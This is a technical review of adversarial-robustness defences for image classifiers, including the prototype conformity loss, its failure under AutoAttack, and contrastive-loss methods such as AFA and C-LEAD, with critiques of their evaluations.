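Huang, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Lyrics Transcription on Music Mixtures with Consistency Loss*, fine-tuned Whisper to transcribe song lyrics and tried to make it invariant to the instruments, which they treated as noise. Training on pairs of the isolated vocals and full mix of each song gave a word error rate of 33.79% on full mixes, slightly worse than the 33.33% they got by choosing one of the two versions at random for each example. Adding a squared-distance penalty at the encoder's output lowered the error rate to 32.36%, and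 all six penalty settings they tried beat training on pairs alone. But a model trained only on isolated vocals reached 32.85%, and it did better than every model with the penalty on Italian and Portuguese songs.

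## Separating classes at several depths with the prototype conformity loss

The speech and image methods in the previous section pull a clean input and its noisy copy together. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, instead pushed classes apart. They argued that tiny perturbations fool an ordinary network because it places inputs from different classes close together in its hidden layers, so a small shift can move an image of a ship into the region for trucks. If the regions were far enough apart, no perturbation within the attacker's budget could move an input from one to another.

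The prototype conformity loss is a contrastive loss that needs no perturbed copies. Each input's positive partner is a learned centre for its own class, and its negatives are the centres of the other classes. Robustness depends on how far a perturbation moves a representation compared with how far the representation must move to change the label. A consistency penalty is meant to reduce the first distance, while the prototype conformity loss is meant only to increase the second.

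### How the loss works

Each class $j$ has a centre $w_j$, a vector of the same length as the representation $f$. The centres are not averages of the training examples. Training adjusts them along with the network's weights. For an input of class $y$, with $k$ classes in total, the loss is

$$L_{PC} = \|f - w_y\| - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq y}\Big(\|f - w_j\| + \|w_y - w_j\|\Big)$$

The first term pulls the input towards its own centre. Inside the sum, the first term pushes the input away from the other centres, and the second pushes the centres away from each other. Suppose two classes have centres at 0 and 4 on a line, and an input of the first class is at 1. Its loss is $1 - (3 + 4) = -6$. Moving the input to its own centre lowers the loss to −8. Leaving it at 1 and moving the second centre from 4 to 6 lowers the loss to −10.

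For CIFAR images, Mustafa and colleagues use ResNet-110, a residual network. They divide it into a few large parts, which they call "layers". Layer 1 is a single convolution, layers 2, 3 and 4 each contain 12 residual blocks, and layer 5 is a fully connected layer with 1,024 units. They apply the loss after layers 3, 4 and 5 and add it to the cross-entropy at the output.

After layers 3 and 4, the loss acts on an auxiliary branch, a short side path that turns the layer's activations into a smaller vector. The branch first averages each feature map over all positions in the image. At layer 3, it then applies a fully connected layer with 512 units. The loss therefore takes less computation, but the constraint is weaker. If a perturbation raises a feature in one corner of the image and lowers it by the same amount in another, the average does not change. At layer 3, the branch's own weights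 can also do some of the separating, so the activations the main network passes on may be less well separated than the branch's output.

The network trains with cross-entropy alone for the first 200 epochs (passes through the training data), then with the prototype loss added for another 300. Starting with cross-entropy presumably means that the classes are already roughly separated when training with the centres begins. The versions with adversarial training also use FGSM or PGD examples, with perturbation budgets drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.05. The network can classify a new image by finding the nearest centre or by using its ordinary output layer. Mustafa and colleagues found that both worked equally well and used the output layer.

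*Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, a 2020 extension by Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, reports that training with the prototype conformity loss takes 102.9 seconds per epoch, compared with 25.9 for cross-entropy. The total is about 8.6 hours for 300 epochs, compared with about 1.2 hours for the 164 epochs used with cross-entropy.

The extension also squares every distance in the loss, which changes its behaviour more than one might expect. Let $\bar w$ be the average of the other classes' centres. The gradient with respect to the representation is then

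$$\frac{\partial L_{PC}}{\partial f} = 2\,(f - w_y) - 2\,(f - \bar w) = 2\,(\bar w - w_y)$$

The position of the input has cancelled out, so every input of a class gets the same push away from the other centres, even if it is already on its own centre. In the two-class example, an input at its centre, 0, has a squared loss of $0 - (16 + 16) = -32$. At −10, far from its centre on the side away from the other class, the loss is $100 - (196 + 16) = -112$. The squared loss as printed therefore does not gather a class around its centre. The 2019 version doesn't have this problem, because no position gives a lower loss than the centre when the centres are fixed. An implementation could also avoid it by weighting the pull more than the push.

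### What a margin between classes guarantees

Mustafa and colleagues support their loss with two propositions about what they call an input's adversarial polytope, the set of representations that an attacker can reach by perturbing the input within the budget.

Contrary to the first proposition, reducing the overlap between the reachable sets of inputs from different classes does not necessarily lower the attacker's success. The classifier gives each point in an overlap a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the two inputs, and an attacker needs only one such point. Cutting the volume of the overlap by 99% may make such a point harder to find but does not remove them all. An attack can also succeed without any overlap if the decision boundary passes through the reachable set.

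The second proposition deals with reachable sets that do not overlap. Let $\lambda$ be the largest distance from the centre of a reachable set to its edge. Mustafa and colleagues conclude that if the two closest inputs of different classes are more than $2\lambda$ apart, the resulting decision boundary is guaranteed to be robust within the budget.

The geometric argument is correct, but it shows only that a safe boundary exists. With $\lambda = 1$ and two inputs at 0 and 3, an attacker can move the first anywhere between −1 and 1 and the second anywhere between 2 and 4. A boundary at 1.5 is safe. One at 0.5 also classifies both clean inputs correctly, but an attacker can push the first input across it.

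For a classifier that picks the nearest centre, the following condition is sufficient. Suppose a perturbation moves the representation by at most $\lambda$ from its clean position. Its distance to the correct centre then grows by at most $\lambda$, and its distance to any other centre shrinks by at most $\lambda$. The label cannot change if, for every other class $j$,

$$\|f - w_j\| - \|f - w_y\| > 2\lambda$$

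In the earlier example, the input at 1 has distances of 1 and 3 from the two centres, so it is safe if $\lambda$ is less than 1.

Training does not ensure this condition, because the loss does not include $\lambda$. Multiplying all the representations and centres in the example by 10 lowers the loss from −6 to −60 and widens the gap between the two distances from 2 to 20. But a perturbation then also moves the representation ten times as far, so the same attacks succeed. The prototype loss can therefore fall without any gain in robustness if the representation expands, just as a consistency penalty can if the representation shrinks.

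Even if training did create a sufficient margin between all the training images, new images would not necessarily have one. The network with the prototype loss classified 90.45% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The other 9.55% are on the wrong side of a boundary even without an attack, and some of the correctly classified images are presumably only just on the right side.

Verifying the guarantee requires computing an upper limit on $\lambda$ for each image, which means solving the attacker's problem over the whole set of allowed perturbations. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper limit, but for a network this deep it would almost certainly be far too large to be useful. Mustafa and colleagues instead show two-dimensional maps in which the classes move apart during training. A caption in the extension describes this as "resulting in a guaranteed robustness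 against adversarial attacks". The maps show clean images and do not measure $\lambda$, so they cannot support that claim.

### The layer ablation

Mustafa and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes or varies one part of a method to see what it contributes. They trained the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, applying the prototype loss at different places in the network, and attacked it with perturbations of at most 0.03.

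| Layers with the prototype loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.80% | 21.40% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 74.30% | 23.71% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 81.92% | 30.96% | 8.04% |
| 3 | 88.75% | 33.74% | 10.47% |
| 4 | 90.51% | 39.90% | 11.90% |
| 5 | 91.11% | 47.02% | 13.56% |
| 4 and 5 | 90.63% | 55.36% | 20.70% |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 90.45% | 67.71% | 27.23% |

Penalising three layers instead of one doubles the accuracy under PGD and lowers clean accuracy by less than a point. Taken at face value, this result supports penalising several layers much more strongly than anything in the speech experiments does.

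The table also supports the argument against applying the loss to early layers. Applying it at layer 1 reduced clean accuracy by 16.5 points and did not improve accuracy under PGD. A single convolution detects edges and patches of colour, which ships and trucks share, so it can do little to separate the two classes.

As with IRL-C, however, each additional layer adds another full-strength penalty. A fair test of the number of layers would also train a network with three times the penalty at layer 5 alone. The extra classification signal could also matter, since one of the paper's formulas adds a cross-entropy term at each branch, although the step-by-step training procedure omits it.

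The extension describes a control for this, a network with ordinary cross-entropy losses after layers 3, 4 and 5. But the results it lists for this control match those of the plain network with no auxiliary losses (90.80% on clean images, 21.4% under FGSM and zero under PGD), so it is unclear whether the control was run.

In the same extension, Mustafa and colleagues replaced their loss with others at the same three depths. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 6.93% with a loss that only pulls inputs towards their class centres, 24.5% with a pairwise contrastive loss, 25.51% with a triplet loss and 27.2% with the prototype loss. On this dataset, pushing classes apart seemed to matter much more than how it was done. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the prototype loss reached 25.9% and the triplet loss only 9.1%, possibly because the prototype loss compares each input with every other class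 at each step, while a triplet contains only one negative.

### How Mustafa and colleagues tested the defence

The headline claim comes from combining the prototype loss with adversarial training.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | PGD examples made on another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 90.80% | 21.4% | 0.01% | 29.1% |
| Prototype loss | 90.45% | 67.7% | 27.2% | 76.4% |
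| Prototype loss, FGSM training | 91.28% | 75.8% | 42.5% | 84.5% |
| Prototype loss, PGD training | 91.89% | 74.9% | 46.7% | 88.8% |

The table has no row for a ResNet-110 trained with PGD but without the prototype loss, so it does not show how much of the 46.7% comes from that loss. Elsewhere in the paper, a network with standard adversarial training keeps 43.70% under the same budget, which would mean the prototype loss adds only three points. At a smaller budget of 0.02, the paper reports 48.5% for standard adversarial training and 39.3% for the prototype loss alone, which makes the hidden-layer penalty the worse defence of the two.

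The attacks were also weak. PGD ran for ten steps, and in the 2019 paper each step was a tenth of the budget, so a pixel could move by at most the budget in total. PGD starts from a random point in the allowed range, so a pixel that starts near one end would need to move almost twice that far to reach the other. The extension reports a larger step, a quarter of the budget, but identical accuracies, so it is unclear which step size produced them.

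Mustafa and colleagues argued that their defence did not rely on gradient masking because it passed three checks. Attacks with many steps succeeded more often than FGSM. Attacks with full access to the network succeeded more often than examples made on another network, a VGG-19. Accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew.

Failing any of these checks would be a bad sign, but a defence can pass them all and still mask gradients. If the gradient is misleading on most images but not all, PGD will still beat FGSM because it adjusts its direction at each step, even if both attacks miss most of the adversarial examples that exist. The comparison with the VGG-19 is even less informative. Examples made for one network often fail on another simply because the networks differ, so the attack with full access can win easily while still being poor. A large enough budget lets the attacker replace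 the image altogether, so zero accuracy at that budget is little evidence of what happens at 0.03.

The paper also tested an adaptive attack, in which PGD maximised the prototype loss together with the cross-entropy. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 44.75% for the network with PGD training, and from 27.2% to 27.09% for the one without adversarial training. There is no sign that the adaptive attack used more steps or had any way around a misleading gradient.

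### The independent re-test

The defence failed an independent re-test almost completely. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, tested dozens of published defences, including the publicly available ResNet-110 of Mustafa and colleagues.

| CIFAR-10 network, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Claimed robust accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
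|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity loss | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |

AutoAttack left 28 of the 10,000 test images correctly classified. The same attacks lowered the accuracy of standard adversarial training by only three percentage points, so they do not defeat every defence.

The results for individual attacks show where the original evaluation went wrong. Croce and Hein ran ordinary PGD with 100 steps and five random starts.

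| Attack on the prototype network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD, step of one tenth of the budget | 17.04% |
| PGD, step of one quarter of the budget | 13.79% |
| PGD, step of twice the budget | 4.39% |
| Automatic step size, cross-entropy objective | 8.16% |
| Automatic step size, logit-ratio objective | 1.13% |
| FAB, which searches for the smallest successful change | 0.71% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 33.91% |
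| Best of the last four for each image (AutoAttack) | 0.28% |

More steps and restarts alone reduce the accuracy to 17.04%, about half the claimed figure. The result for the largest step is unusual. A step of twice the budget moves each pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, and it worked worse than smaller steps on most of the networks Croce and Hein tested. They interpret the exceptions as signs of gradient masking. When the local gradient is a poor guide, an attack that makes large jumps finds more adversarial examples than one that follows the gradient closely.

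Changing the attacker's objective helped even more. When a network is very confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy almost disappears. If the correct class leads every other logit by 100, the gradient contains factors of about $e^{-100}$, or $4 \times 10^{-44}$, which can round to zero in the arithmetic that networks normally use. The attack then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein therefore designed an objective based on a ratio of logits. For a correctly classified image, its basic form is

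$$-\frac{z_y - z_{(2)}}{z_y - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{(2)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the next two highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 10 changes the cross-entropy gradient enormously but leaves this ratio as it was. A version of it that aims at particular wrong classes cut the remaining accuracy from 8.16% to 1.13%. A loss that rewards large distances could well produce large logits, and that would explain part of the masking, although Croce and Hein do not test this explanation for the prototype network.

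Square Attack, which repeatedly queries the network and keeps random changes that help the attack, left 33.91% of images correctly classified, slightly more than the 32.32% claimed for an attack with full access to the network. So if Mustafa and colleagues had used this stronger test instead of examples from a VGG-19, the defence would still have passed their check, even though its true robust accuracy is at most 0.28%.

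The claimed 32.32% matches neither the 27.2% that Mustafa and colleagues report without adversarial training nor the 46.7% they report with it, and the clean accuracy also differs from that of both networks. The re-test therefore does not directly refute the 46.7% claim, and a network with proper adversarial training might keep much of that accuracy. Still, the 91.89% clean accuracy of the network behind that claim gives reason for doubt. Every CIFAR-10 network that kept more than 40% accuracy when Croce and Hein attacked it with a budget of 8/255 per pixel value had a clean accuracy below 90%.

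Results for another defence in the same comparison suggest what adversarial training contributes. Pang and colleagues also replaced the usual classification loss, and Croce and Hein tested that defence with and without adversarial training. One network had 43.48% accuracy under attack and the other had 0%. The first was presumably the adversarially trained one, since its clean accuracy was much lower, at 80.89% compared with 93.52%. The networks also differ in depth, but that could hardly explain such a large gap in robustness.

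The layer ablation should not count as evidence that penalising several layers makes a network more robust. All of its PGD figures come from the same weak attack, and the best of them, 27.23%, is lower than the 32.32% that fell to 0.28% in the re-test. Nobody appears to have repeated the ablation with AutoAttack, so it is not certain that every row would fall to nearly zero. But the rise from 13.56% to 27.23% may well show that each additional penalty made the gradient harder for ten-step PGD to use without removing many adversarial examples.

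The clean accuracies do not depend on any attack, so the re-test does not affect them. Separating classes at layers 1 and 2 therefore probably does lower clean accuracy, at least for this architecture and this loss.

### Two related defences

Hassanin, Radwan and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks in Very Deep Networks*, use a close relative of the prototype conformity loss, the polarised contrastive loss. It also pulls features towards the correct class centre and pushes them away from the others, but it separates the centres by angle instead of distance. They found that with PGD training, deeper residual networks reached worse losses than shallower ones. To fix this, they added a deconvolution block, which maps activations back towards the form of the input, after each convolutional layer. The network joins the outputs of these blocks to its final features,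 which combines information from several depths in one representation instead of penalising each depth separately.

As printed, the objective has the wrong sign. It adds the distances to the other centres, so minimising it would pull each input towards the wrong classes. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes the opposite. The polarised loss also shares the main weakness of the prototype loss, which is that it rewards large distances between classes without limiting how far a perturbation can move a representation. Any gain under PGD would need to be confirmed with attacks that do not depend on the cross-entropy gradient.

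In *Deep Latent Defence*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) use a contrastive loss on hidden layers to detect attacks. They freeze the weights of an adversarially trained classifier and attach encoders, which are small networks that compress a layer's activations into a shorter vector. They train the encoders with adversarial examples too. For a pair of inputs whose vectors are a distance $D$ apart, the contrastive loss is $\frac{1}{2}D^2$ if the inputs belong to the same class and $\frac{1}{2}\max(0, 1 - D)^2$ if they do not. A pair from different classes stops affecting the loss once its vectors are at least 1 apart, so expanding the space cannot lower the loss indefinitely, as it can with the prototype loss.

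A decoder, used only during training, feeds each encoder's output back into the frozen classifier to keep the compressed vector useful for classification. For a new image, the detector finds the 10 nearest training images in each encoder's space and counts how many belong to a class other than the one the classifier predicted. If the total over all encoders is too high, the detector flags the image as adversarial.

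On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the classifier alone resisted 22.59% of PGD attacks with a budget of 0.05. With the detector, the system resisted or flagged 79.69%. When Zizzo and colleagues built an attack to evade the detector, the system resisted or flagged 51.32%, compared with 28.89% for the classifier alone. On MNIST, the detector raised the figure under this adaptive attack from 92.65% to 95.62%.

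The detector still helped on SVHN under the adaptive attack, but it was much less reliable. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.811, meaning it would rate a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one about 81% of the time. At that level, catching more attacks means flagging many more clean images. The 51.32% result is against one adaptive attack, and a better attack might lower it further.

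Zizzo and colleagues got their best results with encoders on the earliest layers, the first three of four on MNIST and the first two of eight on SVHN. This is almost the reverse of where the prototype loss worked best. They attribute it to adversarial images looking more and more like the target class as they pass through the network. In an early layer, an attacked picture of a 3 may still lie among other 3s even though the classifier's final output is 8, and the detector relies on that disagreement. The first layers of a classifier can therefore be useful for detecting attacks even if forcing them to separate the classes ruins its accuracy.

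## Contrastive losses on intermediate layers and on adversarial examples

When Mustafa and colleagues forced the first layer of an image classifier to separate classes, the classifier's clean accuracy fell by 16.5 points. *Contrastive Deep Supervision* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives early layers an easier task. They learn to represent two altered copies of the same picture similarly, and different pictures differently, instead of separating classes such as ships and trucks.

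### Invariance as a target for early layers

The method modifies deep supervision, which attaches a small classifier to each of several intermediate layers and trains it on the class labels. This gives early layers a direct training signal, whereas a signal from the output has to pass back through every later layer and can fade on the way. Zhang and colleagues argue that a loss based on class labels pushes early layers, which normally detect colours and edges, to specialise too soon. They cite earlier work in which deep supervision sometimes lowered the final classifier's accuracy. They say invariance to cropping or colour changes is a low-level property that helps with almost any visual task.

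They divide the network into $K$ stages and attach a projection head to every stage except the last. The head, like the auxiliary branches in the prototype defence, turns the stage's activations into a short vector, here of length 1. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} L_{\text{con}}(z_i)$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy at the output, $z_i$ is the output of the head at stage $i$, and $L_{\text{con}}$ is a version of InfoNCE. For a batch of $N$ images, the training procedure makes two randomly altered copies of each, so every copy has one positive partner and $2N-2$ negatives. The heads are not needed after training.

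| Test accuracy | Ordinary training | Class labels at intermediate layers | Best variant with labels | Contrastive loss at intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.96% | 95.31% | 95.72% | 96.49% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.45% | 78.30% | 78.96% | 80.84% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.30% | 75.37% | 76.57% | 78.25% |

The gain is consistent, but the ImageNet figure probably overstates it. With stronger augmentation, larger batches and 270 epochs instead of 90, the ordinary ResNet-50 reached 77.6%. The contrastive version reached 79.8% with the same augmentation and 350 epochs, so its advantage over a well-trained baseline is about two points rather than three.

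These results are also not a clean test of the argument against labels. Zhang and colleagues use both SimCLR, which needs no labels, and SupCon, which treats all images of the same class as positives and so gives the early layers class information. Their main results do not separate the two losses.

The position of the heads hardly mattered. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 reached 81.07% accuracy with heads on the shallower layers only, 80.99% with heads on the deeper layers only, and 81.23% with heads spread evenly, compared with 77.81% for ordinary training. Adding heads helped up to the fourth, and a fifth made no difference. So a contrastive loss on early layers did no harm here, unlike the prototype loss, which did a great deal of harm when applied to early layers.

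One reason may be that the heads, which have their own convolutional layers, can discard colour while the stages beneath them keep it for later layers to use. That would fit the results on bird species, where colour often matters. Accuracy there rose from 78.50% to 82.10% in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy, object detection and calibration (how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy). Their main experiments include no attacks, so the results are evidence about generalisation rather than adversarial robustness. Better generalisation may not bring robustness. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images with SupCon near the output. It correctly classified 93.44% of clean images, 17.90% under PGD and only 0.02% under AutoAttack.

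### Attacking a loss that has no labels

To make a contrastive loss useful against attacks, the training pairs have to include adversarial examples. An ordinary attack needs a label, because it searches for a perturbation that raises the cross-entropy. Ho and Vasconcelos showed how to attack without one by treating each image in the batch as a class of its own. For image $x_i$, the contrastive loss can be written as

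$$L_i = -\ln \frac{\exp\big(w_i \cdot f(x_i)\big)}{\sum_{k} \exp\big(w_k \cdot f(x_i)\big)}, \qquad w_k = \frac{f(\tilde{x}_k)}{\tau}$$

where $\tilde{x}_k$ is another copy of image $k$. This is the cross-entropy of a classifier whose weights are the representations of the copies. The attack perturbs the copies to raise the sum of the losses:

$$\tilde{x}_k \leftarrow \tilde{x}_k + \epsilon\, \text{sign}\Big(\nabla_{\tilde{x}_k} \sum_i L_i\Big)$$

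Each $w_k$ appears in the denominator for every image in the batch, so the attack moves a copy away from its partner and towards the other images, producing harder positives and harder negatives at the same time.

Methods that aim at robustness usually take several steps. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, use five PGD steps within a budget of 8/255 and then minimise

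$$L = L_{\text{con}}(x', x'') + L_{\text{con}}(x, x_{\text{adv}})$$

up to a common weight. Here $x'$ and $x''$ are randomly altered copies and $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial example. Both kinds of pair seem to be useful. According to *Adversarial Contrastive Learning by Permuting Cluster Assignments* (2022), earlier experiments with different combinations found that using ordinary alterations and adversarial examples together increased robustness.

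Adversarial contrastive pretraining produces only an encoder, the part of the network that computes the representation. A classifier still has to be trained on top of it with labels, and the encoder's robustness may not carry over to the classifier because the two attacks differ. The attack on the contrastive loss changes one picture to make it resemble another, while the attack on the classifier changes a picture to move it across a class boundary. Ghofrani and colleagues found that training only the encoder on adversarial examples did not reliably protect the classifier. Contrastive pretraining without labels did best when they then trained the whole network adversarially with labels.

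*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) addresses this mismatch with a method called AdvCL. AdvCL clusters the training images and uses the clusters as substitute labels. It then makes two adversarial examples of each image, one that raises the contrastive loss and one that raises the cross-entropy for the image's cluster. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, AdvCL outperformed three earlier pretraining methods and standard adversarial training.

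### What labels change

Without labels, some of an image's negatives belong to its own class, about 25 of them in a batch of 256 images from CIFAR-10.

For example, a batch might contain an image of a cat, an adversarial copy with similarity 0.9 to it, another cat with similarity 0.8, and a truck with similarity 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the contrastive loss without labels is about 0.70. If training lowers the other cat's similarity to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.34, even though the cat class is now more spread out.

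The supervised version counts both cats as positives and averages the loss over them:

$$L_{\text{sup}} = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \ln \frac{e^{s_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in A} e^{s_a/\tau}}$$

Here $P$ contains all positives, $A$ contains all positives and negatives, and $s$ is the cosine similarity to the image in question. The loss in the example starts at 0.80 and rises to 1.14 if the other cat image moves away, so training now keeps the cat images together.

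Labels also improve the attack used in training. An attack on the unlabelled loss can succeed by moving the representation of one cat image towards that of another, which does not confuse a classifier. With labels, the attack can raise the loss only by moving an image's representation away from its own class and towards others, so the adversarial examples are closer to the ones a real attacker would want.

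Without adversarial training, labels improve robustness less than accuracy under attack suggests. Ghofrani and colleagues attacked the encoders of two networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, using 40-step PGD with a budget of 4/255. The network trained with labels kept 30.3% accuracy, and the one trained without them kept 19.58%. But their clean accuracies were 93.56% and 84.27%, so most of the gap existed before the attack. With a budget of 16/255, both fell to about 10% or below, which is roughly chance.

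### One training step

Adversarial Feature Alignment (AFA), the method of Park and colleagues, uses labels in both the attack and the training loss. It compares each adversarial example only with clean images. Earlier methods often compared adversarial examples with each other, but Park and colleagues argue that adversarial images are poor indicators of where a class belongs in feature space.

1. Take a batch of labelled images. Keep each original and make two copies with random crops, flips and colour changes.
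2. Perturb the original and one of the copies with ten steps of PGD. Each step raises the supervised loss by moving the representation away from clean images of its own class and towards clean images of other classes.
3. Pass the clean and perturbed images through the network up to its penultimate layer, the last one before the classifier. A projection head turns each result into a vector of length 1.
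4. Compute the supervised contrastive loss among the clean images. Add twice the loss that compares each adversarial example with the clean images.
5. Change the weights of the encoder and the head to reduce the total.

After 400 epochs of this, Park and colleagues remove the head, freeze the encoder, and train a linear classifier on PGD examples for five epochs on CIFAR-10 and 25 on CIFAR-100.

Including clean positives and negatives in the loss helped much more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. When Park and colleagues used only adversarial examples in the loss, accuracy under PGD fell from the full method's 57.77% to 43.04% on CIFAR-10, and from 29.97% to 28.74% on CIFAR-100. They did not report AutoAttack accuracy for this comparison.

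They chose the penultimate layer after classifying images at each layer by their nearest training image. The accuracy of this method got closer to the network's own accuracy at deeper layers. At the first layer, it was about the same for clean and attacked images. This test shows where the effect of the attack becomes visible, which may not be the best place to prevent it.

### How much the penalty adds to adversarial training

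Every defence of this kind already trains on adversarial examples, so the useful comparison is between the same adversarial training with and without the extra loss. Bui, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness*, made this comparison. Their local term is a consistency penalty between each clean image and its adversarial example at one intermediate layer. The global term looks at pairs of different images:

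$$L_{\text{global}} = \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\big[\,w_{ij}\,\|f(x_i) - f(x_j)\|\,\big]$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 for two images of the same class and about −0.01 for two images of different classes, so the loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes images of different classes apart. With ten equally common classes, there are nine times as many pairs from different classes as from the same class, so the total weight of the pull is about eleven times that of the push.

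Bui and colleagues added the global term because they feared that the local term alone would let the representations spread over the whole space. They also added a smoothness loss, which penalises differences between the output probabilities for clean and attacked images.

The MNIST evaluation used 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.325, slightly more than the 0.3 used in training. Adversarial training alone gave 88.1% accuracy under this attack. The local term raised this to 91.43%, the global term to 94.52%, and the remaining terms to 94.96%. Clean accuracy was above 99% throughout.

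On CIFAR-10, the benefit depended heavily on the network. The attack was 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The evaluation also included a stronger version that targets each wrong class in turn and succeeds if any attempt works.

| Network and training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD aimed at every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, adversarial training | 67.86% | 33.12% | 18.73% |
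| Small network, with compactness | 69.09% | 37.67% | 22.58% |
| Residual network, adversarial training | 78.84% | 44.08% | 41.20% |
| Residual network, with compactness | 78.43% | 44.72% | 41.43% |

The gain was 4.6 points on the small network but only 0.6 on the residual network, and 0.2 under the harsher attack. It was larger, about 2.7 points, when the starting point was TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between output probabilities on clean and attacked inputs. But that baseline was much weaker here, with 37.52% accuracy under PGD.

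Bui and colleagues checked for gradient masking by testing their smaller networks against 100 steps of PGD and two related attacks, and the gains remained. But all three attacks rely on the gradient, so they cannot rule out masking. Bui and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which had only just appeared.

Park and colleagues did use it, so AFA is better tested. They trained a ResNet-18 with each method and attacked it at 8/255, with 20 steps for PGD. The figures for the other methods come from their own re-runs.

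| Training, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.87% | 0% | 0% | 75.05% | 0.02% |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.77% | 49.18% | 38.15% | 57.69% | 14.57% |
| TRADES, strong penalty | 80.84% | 51.23% | 40.03% | 57.04% | 15.58% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 80.40% | 54.71% | 49.57% | – | – |
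| AdvCL | 80.24% | 53.93% | 41.08% | 58.40% | 16.83% |
| AFA | 91.01% | 57.77% | 52.05% | 66.14% | 19.02% |

AFA keeps most of its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, unlike the prototype defence. Its clean accuracy is also much higher than that of the other adversarial methods.

The comparison is uneven, though, because AFA trained for 400 epochs on three versions of each image before the classifier was added, while standard adversarial training and TRADES ran for 76 epochs. Adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the network's weights during training, came within 2.5 points of AFA on CIFAR-10 without any contrastive loss.

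Three other details give reason for caution:

- AFA's accuracy rose when PGD took more steps. A stronger attack should not do worse, so the gradient may be misleading in places.
- Park and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that maximised the AFA loss. It fooled the network on 28.99% of images, while ordinary PGD fooled it on 42.23%. They took this as a sign of robustness, but an adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one has simply aimed at the wrong objective.
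- When they continued adversarial training on the whole network after pretraining, its performance fell to about that of existing methods. They concluded that this kind of fine-tuning can damage the encoder.

The most informative test of AFA added it to a strong existing recipe from Wang and colleagues, who had trained a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, with TRADES and a million images from a generative model. At the same batch size and number of epochs, adding the AFA loss raised clean accuracy from 90.91% to 91.79% and accuracy under PGD from 64.18% to 64.31%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 63.07% to 62.94%. The contrastive loss may have improved clean accuracy slightly, but it did not make this network more robust.

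Given these numbers, AFA's clean accuracy of 91.01% on the ResNet-18 also looks surprising, because it matches that of Wang and colleagues' larger network, which was trained on a million more images. An independent re-test of the ResNet-18 would be more useful than further comparisons with weak baselines.

Park and colleagues explain AFA's success through a condition on distances. If the smallest distance between images of different classes exceeds the largest distance between images of the same class, then every image's nearest neighbour has the right label. The reasoning is correct, but their network is far from meeting the condition. With AFA, the smallest distance between classes on clean CIFAR-10 images was 3.67 and the largest distance within a class was 18.10. Both figures were better than the 0.97 and 22.66 from standard adversarial training.

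### When FGSM beats PGD

*C-LEAD* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sur, 2025) reports the highest PGD accuracy among these methods, but its evaluation is the least reliable. The method pretrains an encoder on CIFAR-10 without labels. Each clean image has two positive partners, one made with PGD and one with the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error. The loss is the average of the InfoNCE losses for the two pairs, applied to the encoder's output through a projection head. A linear classifier is then trained on the frozen encoder.

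| Network, budget 0.03 | Clean accuracy | FGSM before → after | PGD before → after | C&W before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.89% | 18.38% → 25.78% | 12.60% → 31.27% | 9.80% → 21.55% |
| ResNet-34 | 89.96% | 19.70% → 53.23% | 14.29% → 61.01% | 17.62% → 58.66% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.38% | 18.47% → 55.28% | 15.59% → 68.67% | 16.40% → 59.85% |

Ghosh and colleagues list one clean accuracy per network and do not say clearly whether they measured it before or after the contrastive training. The defence's effect on accuracy for ordinary images is therefore unknown.

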